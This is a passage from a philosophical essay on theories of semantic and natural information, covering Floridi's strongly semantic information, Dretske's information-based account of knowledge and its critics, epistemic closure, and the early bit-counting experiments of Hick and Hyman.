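In D'Agostino and Floridi's own solution, whether a deduction is informative depends on how one reaches the conclusion. To deduce "snake" from "hawk or snake" and "no hawk", one needs only the information in the premises. But suppose the premises are that there is a hawk or a snake, that the animals hide if there is a hawk, and that they hide if there is a snake. To conclude that the animals hide, one has to assume something the premises do not supply, such as that there is a hawk, and see what follows.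 D'Agostino and Floridi call such temporary assumptions "virtual information". They count deductions that need them as informative, and the more deeply the assumptions are nested, the more demanding the deduction.

This gives an objective sense in which we can learn from logic. It measures how hard a conclusion is to derive from the premises, whereas Carnap and Bar-Hillel measured how many possibilities a sentence excludes. The two results are compatible, and a proof can be a real achievement even if it excludes no possibilities that the axioms left open.

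### Must information be true?

In *Outline of a Theory of Strongly Semantic Information*, Floridi blames the paradox about contradictions on counting false sentences as information. In Floridi's view, false information is no more a kind of information than a false policeman is a kind of policeman. A contradiction therefore can't be information, because it can never be true. Dretske also held that information must be true, for separate reasons to do with signals.

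Floridi also replaced probability with a measure of distance from the actual situation, written θ. It is 0 for a complete and exact description of the situation, +1 for a logical truth and −1 for a contradiction. For any other true sentence, θ is the proportion of possible cases in which the sentence is true, so vaguer truths are further from the situation. For a false description made up of simple statements joined by "and", θ is minus the proportion of those statements that are wrong. The degree of informativeness is then

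ι(s) = 1 − θ²

Suppose there is in fact a hawk and a snake in the clearing, and it is raining.

| Sentence | True or false | θ | ι |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk, snake and rain | true | 0 | 1 |
| Hawk | true | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Hawk or snake | true | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Hawk or no hawk | true | 1 | 0 |
| Hawk, snake and no rain | false | −0.33 | 0.89 |
| No hawk, no snake and no rain | false | −1 | 0 |
| Hawk and no hawk | false | −1 | 0 |

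Floridi squared θ partly so that the first error in a description would lower the score the most, but the formula has the opposite effect. In this example, the first wrong statement lowers the score by 1/9, the second by 3/9 and the third by 5/9.

Coghill (2025), in *Towards a Measure Theory of Semantic Information*, argues that the theory doesn't even remove the paradox. The last row has −1 because Floridi requires it. The rule for false descriptions would give "hawk and no hawk" a θ of −0.5, since only one of its two statements is wrong, and the contradiction would then score 0.75, as much as the true sentence "There is a hawk". The rule also gives −1 to "No hawk, no snake and no rain", which breaks Floridi's condition that only contradictions get that value. Floridi could keep the −1 for contradictions as a special case, but then the formula would not explain why they are uninformative.

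Coghill proposes a replacement that gives contradictions a score of zero. But it also gives every sentence the same score as its negation, so "Not all three of hawk, snake and rain" would score as high as the complete truth. Coghill defends this with the puzzle of two guards, one of whom always lies. Someone who knows which guard is the liar can learn as much from that guard as from the other. That is correct, but this person also knows that the liar's answer is false. Someone who just heard the negated sentence and believed it would exclude only one case in eight, the true one.

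Other philosophers grade sentences by how close they are to the whole truth and do not require them to be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia attributes theories of this kind to Frické, Cevolani and D'Alfonso. These theories avoid the paradox without denying that false sentences can carry information. The encyclopedia also gives an example in their favour. A caterer is preparing for an event that exactly 200 people will attend. "There will be 201 people" is false, but more informative than the true sentence "There will be between 100 and 200 people".

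Floridi's formula also gives high scores to some false sentences. In the table, the description with one mistake scores twice as high as "hawk or snake". Floridi answers that a false sentence can be informative without being information. De Medeiros (2026), in *Floridi's Semantic Information Revisited*, objects that nothing in the formula supports this distinction, so the requirement that information be true comes from outside it.

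Floridi also argues that when a false sentence helps us, the information is in some true part of it. Coghill repeats one of Floridi's examples, in which a man tells a mechanic that his wife left the car lights on and the battery is flat. In fact he left them on, but the mechanic needs to know only that the battery is flat. De Medeiros replies that many scientific models cannot be divided this way. The model of an ideal gas is false of every actual gas, yet no true part of it accounts for its usefulness on its own.

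De Medeiros adds that the theory covers too little of language, because it needs a definite situation from which to measure the distance. "The present King of France is bald" has no obvious situation of this kind, since there is no king for it to describe correctly or incorrectly. Another of de Medeiros's examples, "The average European household consumes 4,200 kWh of electricity per year", seems to pose a less serious problem, because we can read it as a statement about total consumption divided by the number of households, though we would have to work out this reading before calculating anything.

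The paradox gives little reason to require that information be true, because requiring consistency would be enough to exclude contradictions. Floridi's theory, as D'Agostino notes, still gives every logical truth a score of zero, so it does not help explain how deduction can be informative. The truth requirement may still fit one ordinary use of the word "information", since we don't normally say that someone was informed of something false.

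### Meanings taken as given

All these theories apply to sentences whose meanings are already fixed. Carnap and Bar-Hillel could say which state-descriptions a sentence excludes only because they had specified what the names and properties in their language stood for. As with the reversed alarm code, swapping the words "male" and "female" would change what "a is male" excludes but not its cont or inf value, because the weights are symmetric between each basic property and its opposite. The theory specifies a sentence's content as well as its amount of information, but that content comes from the meanings assigned to the language.

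Carnap and Bar-Hillel thought that they lost little by considering only sentences. They suggested that one can ask what information is in the sentence "This sound has been transmitted" instead of what information the sound carries. For the alarm call, the sentence would be "The animal has called". This excludes the cases in which the animal stays silent, but not those in which the clearing is empty, because no rule of logic connects calls with predators. To learn anything about predators from the sentence, a listener would also need evidence of how often calls and predators have occurred together.

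## When does a signal carry the information that something is so?

Calls and predators tend to occur together in the clearing, although the connection is not a logical one. The philosopher Fred Dretske built a theory of content on connections of this kind in a 1981 book, which Dretske (1983) summarises in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*. He wanted to explain what a fuel gauge, a footprint or a pattern of nerve impulses indicates, whether or not anyone interprets it.

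Shannon's averages do not answer this question, because a listener hears one call at a time. Dretske pointed out that one can average the amounts of information in two messages but not their contents. There is no average of the news that his grandmother has had a stroke and the news that his daughter is getting married. He therefore set aside the averages and used the conditional probabilities from which one calculates them. In his definition, a signal r carries the information that s is F exactly when

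p(s is F, given r and k) = 1, and p(s is F, given k alone) < 1

Here s is the thing the signal is about, F is a condition s may be in, and k is what the receiver already knows about the possibilities at the source. A fuel gauge reading carries the information that there is some fuel left if the probability that there is some, given the reading, is 1.

This definition specifies what information a signal carries, not just how much. If a perfectly reliable animal reverses its code, its call will carry the information that no predator is present instead of the information that one is, but the number of bits will stay the same.

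### Knowledge, nesting and laws

The condition about k alone excludes anything that was certain before the signal arrived. For example, the probability that 17 × 19 is 323 is always 1, so no signal carries that information.

Because the definition includes k, one signal can carry different information for different receivers. Stegmann's *Evolution and information* retells Dretske's example of a shell game. A nut is under one of four shells, and some players have already seen that shells 1 and 2 are empty. A newcomer joins, and someone lifts shell 3, which is also empty. For the first players, the empty shell carries the information that the nut is under shell 4, while the newcomer can learn only that the nut is not under shell 3.

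This looks circular, because Dretske went on to define knowledge in terms of information. He replied that applying the definition repeatedly removes k. The first players learned about shells 1 and 2 from earlier signals, and if we trace their knowledge back far enough, we should reach signals whose information did not depend on prior knowledge. Scarantino, in *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker*, knows of no detailed version of this reply.

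A signal normally carries many pieces of information at once. If a sound carries the information that the doorbell is ringing, and the ringing carries the information that something is pressing the button, then the sound carries both pieces of information. Dretske describes the second as nested in the first. Sentences are different. When Herman says that he won't come to a party, his words mean only that, although his saying them may also carry the information that he can speak English.

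Dretske also required a lawful connection between the signal and its source. If two rooms are both at 72°F, a thermometer in one of them carries information about that room only, because it would still read 72°F if the other room were colder. Similarly, if all the spheres in some place happen to be plastic, a brain state that depends on an object's being spherical carries the information that the object is a sphere but not that it is plastic. Beliefs are selective in the same way, since someone can believe that a man is their cousin without believing that he is Susan's husband, even if he is both. Dretske saw this as evidence that information has some of the properties needed to explain belief.

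In the book, Dretske explained that by a probability of 1 he meant that a law of nature prevents r from occurring when s is not F. Scarantino points out that this explanation isn't equivalent to the first definition, because it leaves out k. The shell game satisfies the first definition, but no law connects an empty third shell, on its own, with a nut under the fourth.

On either version, a signal can carry the information that s is F only if s is F. Information in this sense is factive, like what the philosopher Paul Grice called natural meaning in 1957. According to Grice, spots can mean measles only if the patient has measles, but three rings on a bus's bell can mean that the bus is full even when it is half empty, because this meaning comes from a convention. Because of the similarity to natural meaning, philosophers call what Dretske was trying to define "natural information".

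### Why Dretske required certainty

Dretske gave three arguments for setting the probability at 1. One is that if 0.9 were enough, a signal could carry the information that s is F and the information that s is G without carrying the information that s is both, which he found unacceptable. For example, if the signal gave each a probability of 0.91 and the two were independent, the probability of both would be 0.83, which is below the threshold.

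His next argument relies on what he called the xerox principle: if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A. A perfect copy of a perfect copy should lose nothing. But if a probability of 0.9 were enough to carry information, the principle could fail. B could have a probability of 0.91 given C, and A a probability of 0.91 given B, while A's probability given C was below 0.9. C would then not carry the information that A, even though each step met the threshold. This can't happen if the probability at each step must be 1.

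Shannon's theory does not support Dretske's claim that information could not flow without the xerox principle. The data-processing inequality sets an upper limit on what a copy can carry. It does not guarantee that the copy carries everything, as the xerox principle does, because in Shannon's theory that is true only of copying without loss. In the chain of second-hand alarms, for example, information still flowed, in decreasing amounts. The xerox principle is necessary only if information that something is so must arrive whole or not at all.

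The third argument is that any threshold below 1 would be arbitrary and would break the link between information and knowledge. Suppose a bag contains 94 red balls and 6 white ones, and someone draws a ball without looking. They can't know the ball is red just from knowing what was in the bag. Dretske asked why we should then suppose they have the information that it is red.

These arguments work against anyone who would lower the threshold from 1 to 0.9 or 0.99. They work less well against someone who rejects thresholds and says that a signal can carry information about a predator to a greater or lesser degree. The argument about the bag also assumes that whoever has information is in a position to know, which a biologist studying alarm calls need not accept.

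### What the definition excludes

The probability that a predator is near, given an alarm call, is 0.75, so by Dretske's definition the call does not carry the information that a predator is near. The probability that no predator is near, given silence, is 0.964, which is also too low. The animal's behaviour therefore provides 0.412 bits about predators without carrying the information that one is near or that none is.

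Only false alarms affect whether a call carries the information that a predator is present. If the animal still missed one predator in ten but never called when there was none, each call would carry that information. Its silence would still not carry the information that the clearing was safe.

Scarantino calls this the "Stringency Problem" and lists six signals that scientists commonly describe as carrying information, including a vervet monkey's eagle alarm, a frown, deer tracks in snow and a honeybee's dance. Scarantino thinks none of them makes what it indicates certain. Dretske himself had used animal tracks and the bee dance as examples of information. Stegmann adds tree growth rings, which scientists successfully use to estimate a tree's age, although a severe cold spell can produce an extra ring.

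Dretske could reply that we should treat some conditions, such as the soundness of a doorbell's wires, as fixed when we work out the probabilities. Scarantino answers that this doesn't cover common causes of error, such as children who ring the bell and run away.

The requirement of a law is even harder to meet. Rogers (2007), in *Is Dretske's Theory of Information Naturalistically Grounded?*, argues that the regularities among everyday objects are only approximate. No material exactly obeys Ohm's law, for instance, which relates voltage to current. Classical physics does have laws without exceptions, but they connect complete descriptions of all the particles in an isolated system, and a fuel gauge is not isolated. By 1988 Dretske no longer required a law, only that something explain why the correlation persists, but he still required the correlation to be perfect.

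### Replacing probabilities with counterfactuals

In 2006 Jonathan Cohen and Aaron Meskin proposed an account that uses neither probabilities nor k. On their account, one event carries information about another if the first would not have happened without the second. A ringing doorbell carries the information that someone is at the door if it would not have rung with nobody there. They exclude cases in which the second event had to happen, because philosophers usually count any statement about what would have happened in an impossible situation as trivially true.

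This account keeps information factive and independent of what anyone knows, so one can use it to define knowledge without circularity. The account is also less strict about the alarm call. Suppose all the animal's false alarms are reactions to falling branches, and on this occasion there is a hawk and no branch is falling. The animal would not have called without the hawk, so this call carries information about it, even though a quarter of its calls are false.

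Dropping k causes a problem in the shell game. If the nut had not been under shell 4, it might have been under shell 1 or 2, and shell 3 would still have been empty. So on this account, the empty third shell does not carry the information that the nut is under shell 4, even for players who saw the first two shells lifted. Scarantino raised this objection in *Shell games, information, and counterfactuals* (2008). He argued that the account misses genuine cases of information and so loses explanatory power.

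Cohen and Meskin could reply that the three empty shells carry the information together, since they would not all have been empty if the nut had not been under shell 4. This seems a reasonable description of what the first players saw, but it means that the third shell did not carry the decisive information by itself, as one would normally say it did.

The account also fails to guarantee the xerox principle. Suppose one animal watches only the sky and calls because it sees a hawk, and a second animal calls because it hears the first. The hawk's presence keeps a snake away. Without the hawk, the first animal would have been silent. If the hawk had been there but the first animal had overlooked it, the second would have been silent too. But if the hawk had not been there, the snake would have come and the second animal would have called on seeing it. So the second call carries information about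 the first, and the first carries information about the hawk, but the second does not carry information about the hawk.

### Imperfect correlations that hold for a reason

Ruth Millikan tried to keep information factive while allowing imperfect correlations. Stegmann's *Prospects for probabilistic theories of natural information* describes her early-2000s theory of "local information". In this theory, an event of one kind can carry information about another if the two kinds are correlated within some region and period, and the correlation persists for a reason. The correlation must also be strong enough to have influenced the use of the sign, through learning or natural selection. One kind of event need not cause the other. For example, some marine bacteria in the northern hemisphere use the direction of magnetic north to find water low in oxygen. The two directions stay aligned, although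 they have separate causes.

For Millikan, a signal carries the information that something is so only if it arises in the usual way. A call provoked by a predator carries the information that a predator is there, but an identical call provoked by a branch doesn't. This fits ordinary speech fairly well, since people wouldn't normally say that the second call informed anyone of a predator.

Stegmann objects that correlation can't explain why a true alarm call carries the information that a predator is present and a false one doesn't. Both calls belong to the same type, and only the type correlates with predators, imperfectly, so something else must explain the difference. The obvious candidate is what caused the particular call. Karen Neander took this approach in 2013, holding that an effect carries the information that its cause occurred. This excludes false alarms, but it also excludes signs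 that aren't caused by what they indicate. A falling barometer indicates a coming storm, but the storm doesn't cause the fall, because a drop in air pressure causes both.

Millikan later gave up local information, partly because she saw no objective way to choose the region and period over which to measure a correlation. The same problem arose in the example of the clearing, which predators visited more often in summer than in winter.

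### Changing the probabilities

Scarantino and Piccinini (2010), in *Information Without Truth*, drop the requirement of certainty. On their view, a signal carries natural information about something if it raises the probability of that thing. A ringing doorbell carries information about a visitor even when a child has pressed the button and run away, because visitors are more likely when the bell rings. The alarm call raises the probability of a predator from 0.25 to 0.75, so it carries information about predators whether the alarm is true or false.

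Dretske, like Floridi, denied that false information is a kind of information. Scarantino and Piccinini reply that "false information" may work like "false testimony", which is still testimony. But they disagree with Dretske less about natural signals. They accept that a signal carries the information *that* there is a visitor only if there is one. They add that it can carry information *about* a visitor even when there is none, and Dretske had allowed that information about something comes in degrees. The remaining question is whether information *that* something is so or information *about* it explains what animals do.

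Experiments by the psychologist Robert Rescorla, which Stegmann describes, favour degrees. Rescorla gave rats electric shocks, sometimes after a tone.

| Chance of a shock with the tone | Chance of a shock without it | Learned association |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0% | maximum |
| 20% | 0% | nearly maximum |
| 20% | 20% | hardly any |

The tone never made a shock certain, so by Dretske's definition it never carried the information that one was coming. The rats nevertheless learned to expect shocks. The last two rows show that their learning depended on the change in probability, because the tone came with a shock equally often in both.

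Other experiments show that this change must be measured relative to what the rat can already predict. Rats that have learned to expect a shock after a noise do not learn to expect one from a light that later accompanies the noise, even though shocks are more likely when the light is on. Scarantino's own version of the theory can explain this because it makes information relative to background data, which play the role of Dretske's k. Once the rat has heard the noise, the light does not change the probability of a shock.

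However, probabilities do not fully determine what animals learn. Quails that fall ill after drinking blue water learn to avoid it, but quails that fall ill after drinking flavoured water don't. Stegmann concludes that changes in probability are important in explaining animal behaviour, but doubts that scientists always mean this by "information". A vervet monkey's eagle alarm raises the probability that an eagle is approaching, but also that something with two eyes is approaching and that other monkeys will run into the bushes. Researchers who study the monkeys say only that the alarm carries the information that an eagle or other aerial predator is approaching. Stegmann thinks this is because they are describing what the call makes a listener represent.

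Scarantino openly gives up two of Dretske's aims. A signal that only changes probabilities does not usually enable anyone to know something, so he can no longer define knowledge as belief caused by information. Information is also no longer wholly independent of minds, because it depends on background data that a receiver might have. He compares this to the way evidence supports a hypothesis, which is an objective matter once the background assumptions are fixed.

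Dretske's argument about conjunctions also applies to this theory, even though it has no threshold. Suppose hawks and snakes each visit the clearing independently one time in five, and an animal calls exactly when one of them is there without the other. The call raises the probability of a hawk from 0.2 to 0.5, and does the same for a snake, but lowers the probability of both being there from 0.04 to zero. One therefore can't combine the things a signal makes more likely into a single content. Scarantino avoids having to combine them by describing a signal's content as a list of how the signal affects the probability of each possible state.

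A weaker form of the xerox principle still holds for the chain of alarms. Even a third-hand call raises the probability of a predator from 0.25 to about 0.51.

Defenders of the theory still have to say what information a false alarm carries. If it carries the information that a predator is present, then natural information can be false. Stegmann suggests that Scarantino and Piccinini can avoid this by saying that the call carries the information that a predator is present with some increased probability. That information is true even when the alarm is false, provided there are objective facts about such probabilities. Information would then be factive again, although what must be true is a statement about probability.

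### How much of this is Shannon's theory?

Dretske's requirement of certainty can look like a result of Shannon's theory. As Adams explains, a signal that carries the information that an event happened must carry as much information as the event generated. To measure this for a single signal, Scarantino uses a formula from the information theorist Robert Fano:

log₂ ( p(s is F, given r) / p(s is F) )

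Averaging the value of Fano's formula over all combinations of signals and outcomes gives Shannon's mutual information. A predator is present with probability 0.25, so its presence generates 2 bits. Given a call, the probability is 0.75, so the formula gives log₂ (0.75 / 0.25) = log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits, for a call and a predator. This is log₂ (1 / 0.75), or 0.415 bits, less than the predator's presence generates. The two amounts are equal only when the probability of the outcome given the signal is 1.

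The requirement that the two amounts match comes from Dretske's view of what it takes to learn that something is so. Shannon's theory doesn't require a match, since it allows for equivocation.

Scarantino shows that Dretske's own measure for single signals was also faulty. Dretske took the surprisal of the outcome and subtracted the uncertainty that remained after the signal. For a predator and an alarm call, this gives 2 − 0.811, or 1.189 bits. A sound unrelated to predators would get the same result, because it would also leave 0.811 bits of uncertainty.

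The final definition needs none of these measures, because it depends only on whether a probability is 1 or less than 1. Chater (1989), in *Information and Information Processing*, recast a revised version of the theory in propositional logic and concluded that Shannon's ideas have little role in it. The condition then becomes, roughly, that r and k together guarantee that s is F, while k alone does not. This resembles Carnap and Bar-Hillel's idea that a sentence's content is the possibilities it excludes, except that here the laws of nature, as well as logic, exclude possibilities.

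Rogers goes further and argues that Dretske's information is inconsistent with Shannon's. This seems too strong, because Shannon's theory allows a signal that leaves no uncertainty as a special case. Dretske took from Shannon the picture of a source with several possible outcomes and a signal whose probabilities depend on them. He added the demands for certainty and a lawful connection, the reference to the receiver's knowledge, and the description of the source as being F. The requirement of truth follows from the first two. Scarantino's theory is closer to Shannon's because it uses the whole range of probabilities, but it too needs someone to supply the list of states and the background data.

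## Is knowledge belief caused by information?

Dretske required signals to give certainty partly because he wanted to define knowledge in terms of information. On his analysis, someone knows that s is F if the information that s is F causes or sustains their belief that s is F. This covers only what people learn about particular things by perceiving them, for example that a bottle still has some wine in it. Philosophers had traditionally defined knowledge as true belief with a good justification. Dretske thought that someone looking at the bottle in good light needs no reasons or evidence to know there is wine left, and he wanted to allow that a frog or a dog could know things too.

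### The coded knock

Dretske argues that information can cause a belief, even though a physical event such as a sound may seem to be the whole cause. In his example, a friend has agreed to announce their arrival by three quick knocks, a pause and three more quick knocks. The sound has a loudness, a pitch and a pattern, but only the pattern carries the information that the friend has arrived. If the pattern makes the listener believe that the friend has arrived, Dretske says that the information caused the belief. The knocks may also frighten a fly or rattle the windows, but the information did not cause these effects, because any knocks of the same loudness would have done the same.

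Now suppose that the listener would have taken any knock to be the friend's. The friend gives the right signal and the listener forms a true belief, but the pattern of the knocks does not influence that belief. If someone else could have been knocking, the listener does not know that the friend has arrived. Saying that information caused a belief therefore means saying which physical properties of the signal produced it. Speaking this way is most useful when many different inputs lead to the same belief. A driver can see that the fuel is low from many angles and in many kinds of light, and all these views carry the same information.

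Dretske holds that a belief can be knowledge even if the belief itself is not a reliable sign of the facts. A gullible person might believe there were elephants in the garden just because someone said so. But if that person sees elephants there, they still know the elephants are there.

The right signal can cause a true belief in the wrong way. Jäger (2004), in *Skepticism, Information, and Closure*, mentions an objection by the philosopher Alvin Plantinga, in which a signal triggers a device that produces the belief by stimulating the person's brain. Jäger therefore adds that the causal chain must not be "deviant", but notes that philosophers have found it hard to say what this means.

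### Luck, twins and lotteries

In 1963 Edmund Gettier showed that a justified true belief can fall short of knowledge. For example, a driver's fuel gauge is stuck at half full when the tank is a quarter full. The driver has no reason to distrust the gauge, so he believes that the tank is half full and deduces that it is not empty. His conclusion is justified and true, but it is true by luck. As Dretske explains, such cases arise because someone can be justified in believing something false and then deduce something true from it. But a person cannot have the information that something is so unless it is so. The stuck gauge also doesn't carry the information that there is some fuel, because it would give the same reading if the tank were empty.

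The analysis also explains why someone who sees Jimmy come through the door may not know that it is Jimmy. If it could be his identical twin Johnny, the sight does not carry the information that it is Jimmy, even if Johnny rarely comes home so early. The Informational Turn's *Dretske’s Account of Knowledge Against Some Epistemological Cases* gives a similar explanation of a well-known case in which a visitor sees the only real barn in a county with nine barn façades. The probability that the visitor is looking at a real barn is 1/10. A visitor who knew which nine were façades could learn from the same view that this was a barn.

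A lottery supports the demand for certainty in the same way as Dretske's bag of red and white balls, but with a much higher probability. If there are a million tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 0.999999 probability of losing. Yet it seems nobody can know before a fair draw that their ticket will lose. On Dretske's account, ticket holders lack this information because a little equivocation remains.

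### Errors and channel conditions

If the probability must be exactly 1, however, people may know almost nothing. Suppes, in *Probability and information*, objects that Dretske has replaced the real world with an idealised one. A Geiger counter in a real experiment misses some particles and gives some false clicks, but it would be absurd to say the experiment conveys no information. Dretske writes that a boiler attendant knows the pressure by looking at the gauge. Suppes replies that the attendant can know at most what the gauge reads, and cites more than a century of work in physics on estimating such instruments' errors.

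Dretske answers that one can calculate probabilities only after treating some conditions as fixed. The spring in a meter could weaken, the resistance of its wires could change, or a prankster could interfere, but an engineer who calls the meter a noiseless channel sets these possibilities aside. Dretske calls the fixed conditions "channel conditions", and philosophers call the excluded possibilities irrelevant alternatives. If every logically possible fault counted, he argues, everything would be noise and no signal would carry information. He compares ignoring such faults to calling a refrigerator empty even though it is full of air.

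The reply deals with broken springs and pranksters better than with random error. Even a well-maintained gauge makes small errors. The attendant could claim to know only that the pressure is within some distance of the reading. But physicists usually describe such errors with a bell-shaped curve, which gives every finite range a probability below 1.

It is also unclear what makes an alternative irrelevant. Low probability is not enough, because the lottery player is not entitled to ignore a one-in-a-million chance, and a meter's spring may well fail more often than that. Suppose again that falling branches cause all the animal's false alarms. If we treat the absence of falling branches as a channel condition, a predator is certain given a call, and the animal's behaviour provides 0.652 bits. If we count the branches, the probability of a predator given a call is 0.75, and the behaviour provides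 0.412 bits. Chater concludes that a signal has informational properties only relative to a chosen idealisation.

Dretske admitted that the choice has an arbitrary or pragmatic element, but said that our concept of knowledge has the same element. Some philosophers agree. Weatherson (2024) argues in *Knowledge* that what someone knows depends on their interests. Contextualists hold instead that the standards for truly saying that someone "knows" vary with the conversation. Dretske (2014) rejects contextualism in *The Case against Closure*, arguing that it would mean people lose their knowledge merely by thinking about a deceiving demon, which would make philosophers the most ignorant people in the world.

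To avoid this result, Dretske needs facts about the situation, such as how stable the branches are, to determine which alternatives are relevant. These facts could help, but they do not determine how much stability is enough. A biologist studying false alarms has a reason to treat the branches as relevant, while one studying hearing may not. What a signal carries is objective once the channel conditions are fixed, but interests can influence which conditions someone fixes.

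### Does knowing something mean knowing what follows from it?

Most philosophers think people can extend their knowledge by deduction. If someone knows one thing, sees that another follows from it and believes the second for that reason, they know the second too. This principle is called closure. Dretske denied it, and his best-known example, described in Alspector-Kelly's *Epistemic Closure*, is a visit to a zoo. A visitor sees a zebra and knows that it is a zebra. It follows that the animal is not a mule disguised as a zebra. But a disguised mule would look the same, and the visitor has not washed the animal or tested its DNA. Dretske concluded that the visitor knows it is a zebra but not that it isn't a disguised mule.

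The same reasoning applies to ordinary beliefs about the world. Someone who sees cookies in a jar can deduce that they are not a brain in a vat being fed the experience of cookies, but they cannot find that out by looking into the jar. Dretske argues that if people had to know such things to know about cookies, they would know almost nothing. He thinks closure fails only for "heavyweight" implications that perception cannot establish. Someone who can see cookies in the jar can also see that the jar isn't empty.

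Many philosophers find this harder to accept than scepticism. It allows someone to say "I know I have hands, but I don't know that I'm not a handless brain in a vat", which sounds absurd. Dretske replies that a remark can sound absurd and still be true. His example is "The refrigerator is empty, but has lots of things in it", said of a refrigerator full of gas molecules.

Dretske's own definition of information seems to count against him. Jäger points out that if a claim has probability 1, so does whatever it entails. If the look of the animal makes it certain that it is a zebra, it also makes it certain that it isn't a disguised mule. For the look to carry this information, the probability that the animal isn't a disguised mule, given only the visitor's prior knowledge k, must also be less than 1. Jäger thinks that it is, because Dretske agrees with the sceptic that we are not entitled to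 be certain that sceptical hypotheses are false. The look would then carry the information that the animal isn't a disguised mule. Since the look also causes the visitor to believe this, by way of the belief that the animal is a zebra, the visitor would know both.

Baumann (2006), in *Information, Closure, and Knowledge*, replies that being unable to know something does not make it improbable. For example, we may be unable to know whether Goldbach's conjecture about prime numbers is true, but we can infer nothing from this about its probability. Baumann adds that k consists of ordinary facts about the world, which already entail that there is a world. Given k, the probability that there is a world is therefore 1 before any signal arrives. Looking into the cookie jar cannot raise that probability, so the look does not carry the information that there is a world.

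The same result follows for the zebra without asking what k entails. Suppose one in a thousand animals that look like zebras is a disguised mule. The look then gives a probability of at most 0.999 that the animal is a zebra, so by Dretske's definition it does not carry the information that the animal is a zebra. It can carry that information only if the probability of a disguised mule, which would look the same, was zero before anyone looked. But then the look carries no information about whether the animal is a disguised mule. So a signal that carries the information that something is so does not carry the information that a perfect imitation is absent.

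Shackel (2006), in *Shutting Dretske's door*, also finds two flaws in Jäger's argument, but argues that Dretske is committed to a different closure principle, and so to closure in some cases where he wanted to deny it. Baumann, responding to a draft of Shackel's paper, notes that the principle applies only if the conclusion was uncertain given k, and holds that the denial of a sceptical hypothesis is never uncertain given k. Shackel suggests that k might contain only logic, mathematics and facts about one's own experience, which do not entail that there is a material world. But if k left it possible that the visitor was a brain in a vat, looking into the jar would not make it certain that there were cookies in it either.

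The clause about k therefore means that information is not closed under entailment. It does not always pass even from a conjunction to its parts. A signal that carries the information that there is a snake also carries the information that there is a snake and 17 × 19 = 323, since the two are equally probable in every circumstance. It does not carry the information that 17 × 19 = 323, which was already certain. "It is a zebra" is likewise logically equivalent to "It is a zebra and not a disguised mule". As Alspector-Kelly shows, Dretske had accepted in 1970 that knowledge passes between equivalent sentences and from a conjunction to its parts. Together these steps lead from knowing that the animal is a zebra to knowing that it isn't a disguised mule. The information account could avoid this conclusion by rejecting the step from a conjunction to its parts, but then someone could know a conjunction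 without knowing one of its parts.

Jäger reports that Dretske at first agreed with his criticism. Dretske later accepted that the defence based on k was technically correct, but thought it did little to answer the sceptic. If k, which is supposed to be what the visitor knows, already entails that there is a material world, the sceptic can ask how the visitor came to know k.

The defence also fails to show that knowledge is not closed. It shows that one cannot find out by looking that a zebra is not a disguised mule, but one might know this in another way. In Dretske's own example, a guest who tasted the wine earlier can see that some is left in the bottle. The guest can't see that it isn't coloured water, but knows this from tasting it. Vogel similarly argues that zoo visitors have good evidence against disguised mules because they know what zoos are for.

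No earlier tasting would show that one isn't a brain in a vat. Mattingly (2023), in *The Information-Theoretic Account of Knowledge, Closure and the KK Thesis*, argues that Dretske's account still keeps closure but rejects the "KK thesis", which says that anyone who knows something also knows that they know it. On this view, we can know a great deal about the world if scepticism is false, but we cannot know that it is false.

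### Accuracy without certainty

Suppes recommended accepting that information can be partial and that it decays as people pass it on. One can connect information of this kind to epistemology by asking how much a signal improves the accuracy of someone's probabilities. Suppose that a listener gives a probability q(x) to each possible state x, and that the score is the logarithm of the probability given to the state that turns out to be true:

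score = log₂ q(x)

A listener who is certain of the truth scores 0, and all other scores are negative. Listeners can expect to score highest by reporting the probabilities they actually hold.

A listener whose probabilities match those in the world has an expected score, before the signal, of

Σ p(x) log₂ p(x) = −H(X)

After a signal y, the expected score is minus the entropy of X given y. Averaged over all the signals, this is −H(X|Y), or minus the equivocation. The expected gain is therefore

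−H(X|Y) − (−H(X)) = H(X) − H(X|Y) = I(X;Y)

For the alarm call, the expected score rises from −0.811 to −0.399. This gain of 0.412 bits is the mutual information, which is an average over four cases.

| Case | How often | Probability given to the truth before | After | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predator, call | 0.225 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.585 |
| Predator, silence | 0.025 | 0.25 | 0.036 | −2.807 |
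| No predator, call | 0.075 | 0.75 | 0.25 | −1.585 |
| No predator, silence | 0.675 | 0.75 | 0.964 | 0.363 |

The listener becomes less accurate one time in ten, but more accurate on average. The table also shows that taking account of a call improves the expected score by 0.792 bits, even though the call does not reduce the listener's uncertainty. Listeners who ignored the call and kept their old probabilities would have an expected score of −1.604, compared with −0.811 for those who take account of it.

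A listener must use the right probabilities to obtain the gain. One who believed that the animal used the reversed code would do 1.63 bits worse on average than one who ignored it. The result also depends on logarithmic scoring. Another common rule penalises the squared difference between the probability of a predator and the truth, counted as 1 if there is a predator and 0 if not. Under that rule, the alarm call reduces the expected penalty by 0.107, which is not the mutual information. One reason to prefer logarithmic scoring is that the scores for two independent questions add up to the score for both together.

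Accuracy in this sense is different from knowledge. Someone with a lottery ticket can expect an almost perfect score on whether it will lose, even before the result is announced. The announcement raises the expected score by only about 0.00002 bits, yet the ticket holder doesn't know the result until then. Luck can also make a belief accurate without making it knowledge. A stuck fuel gauge provides no mutual information about the fuel level, but a driver who trusts it will score well whenever the level happens to match the reading.

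The score also doesn't measure how important a question is. Learning the result of a fair coin toss improves the expected score by 1 bit, more than twice as much as hearing whether the animal calls. An animal that cared only about expected accuracy would therefore do better to watch the coin than to listen for alarm calls.

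## What do measurements in bits tell us about minds?

The probabilities in the clearing example are invented, but psychologists have measured real ones. In the early 1950s, several began to treat a person as a channel, with stimuli as input and responses as output, and to calculate how many bits the person transmitted.

### Lamps and keys

In an experiment that the British psychologist William Hick published in 1952, between two and ten lamps flashed in random order, and participants had to press the key that matched each lamp. Their reaction times grew with the logarithm of the number of lamps, so going from two lamps to four slowed them about as much as going from four to eight. A year later the American psychologist Ray Hyman also varied how often each light came on, and found that the average reaction time followed the entropy:

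average reaction time = a + b × H

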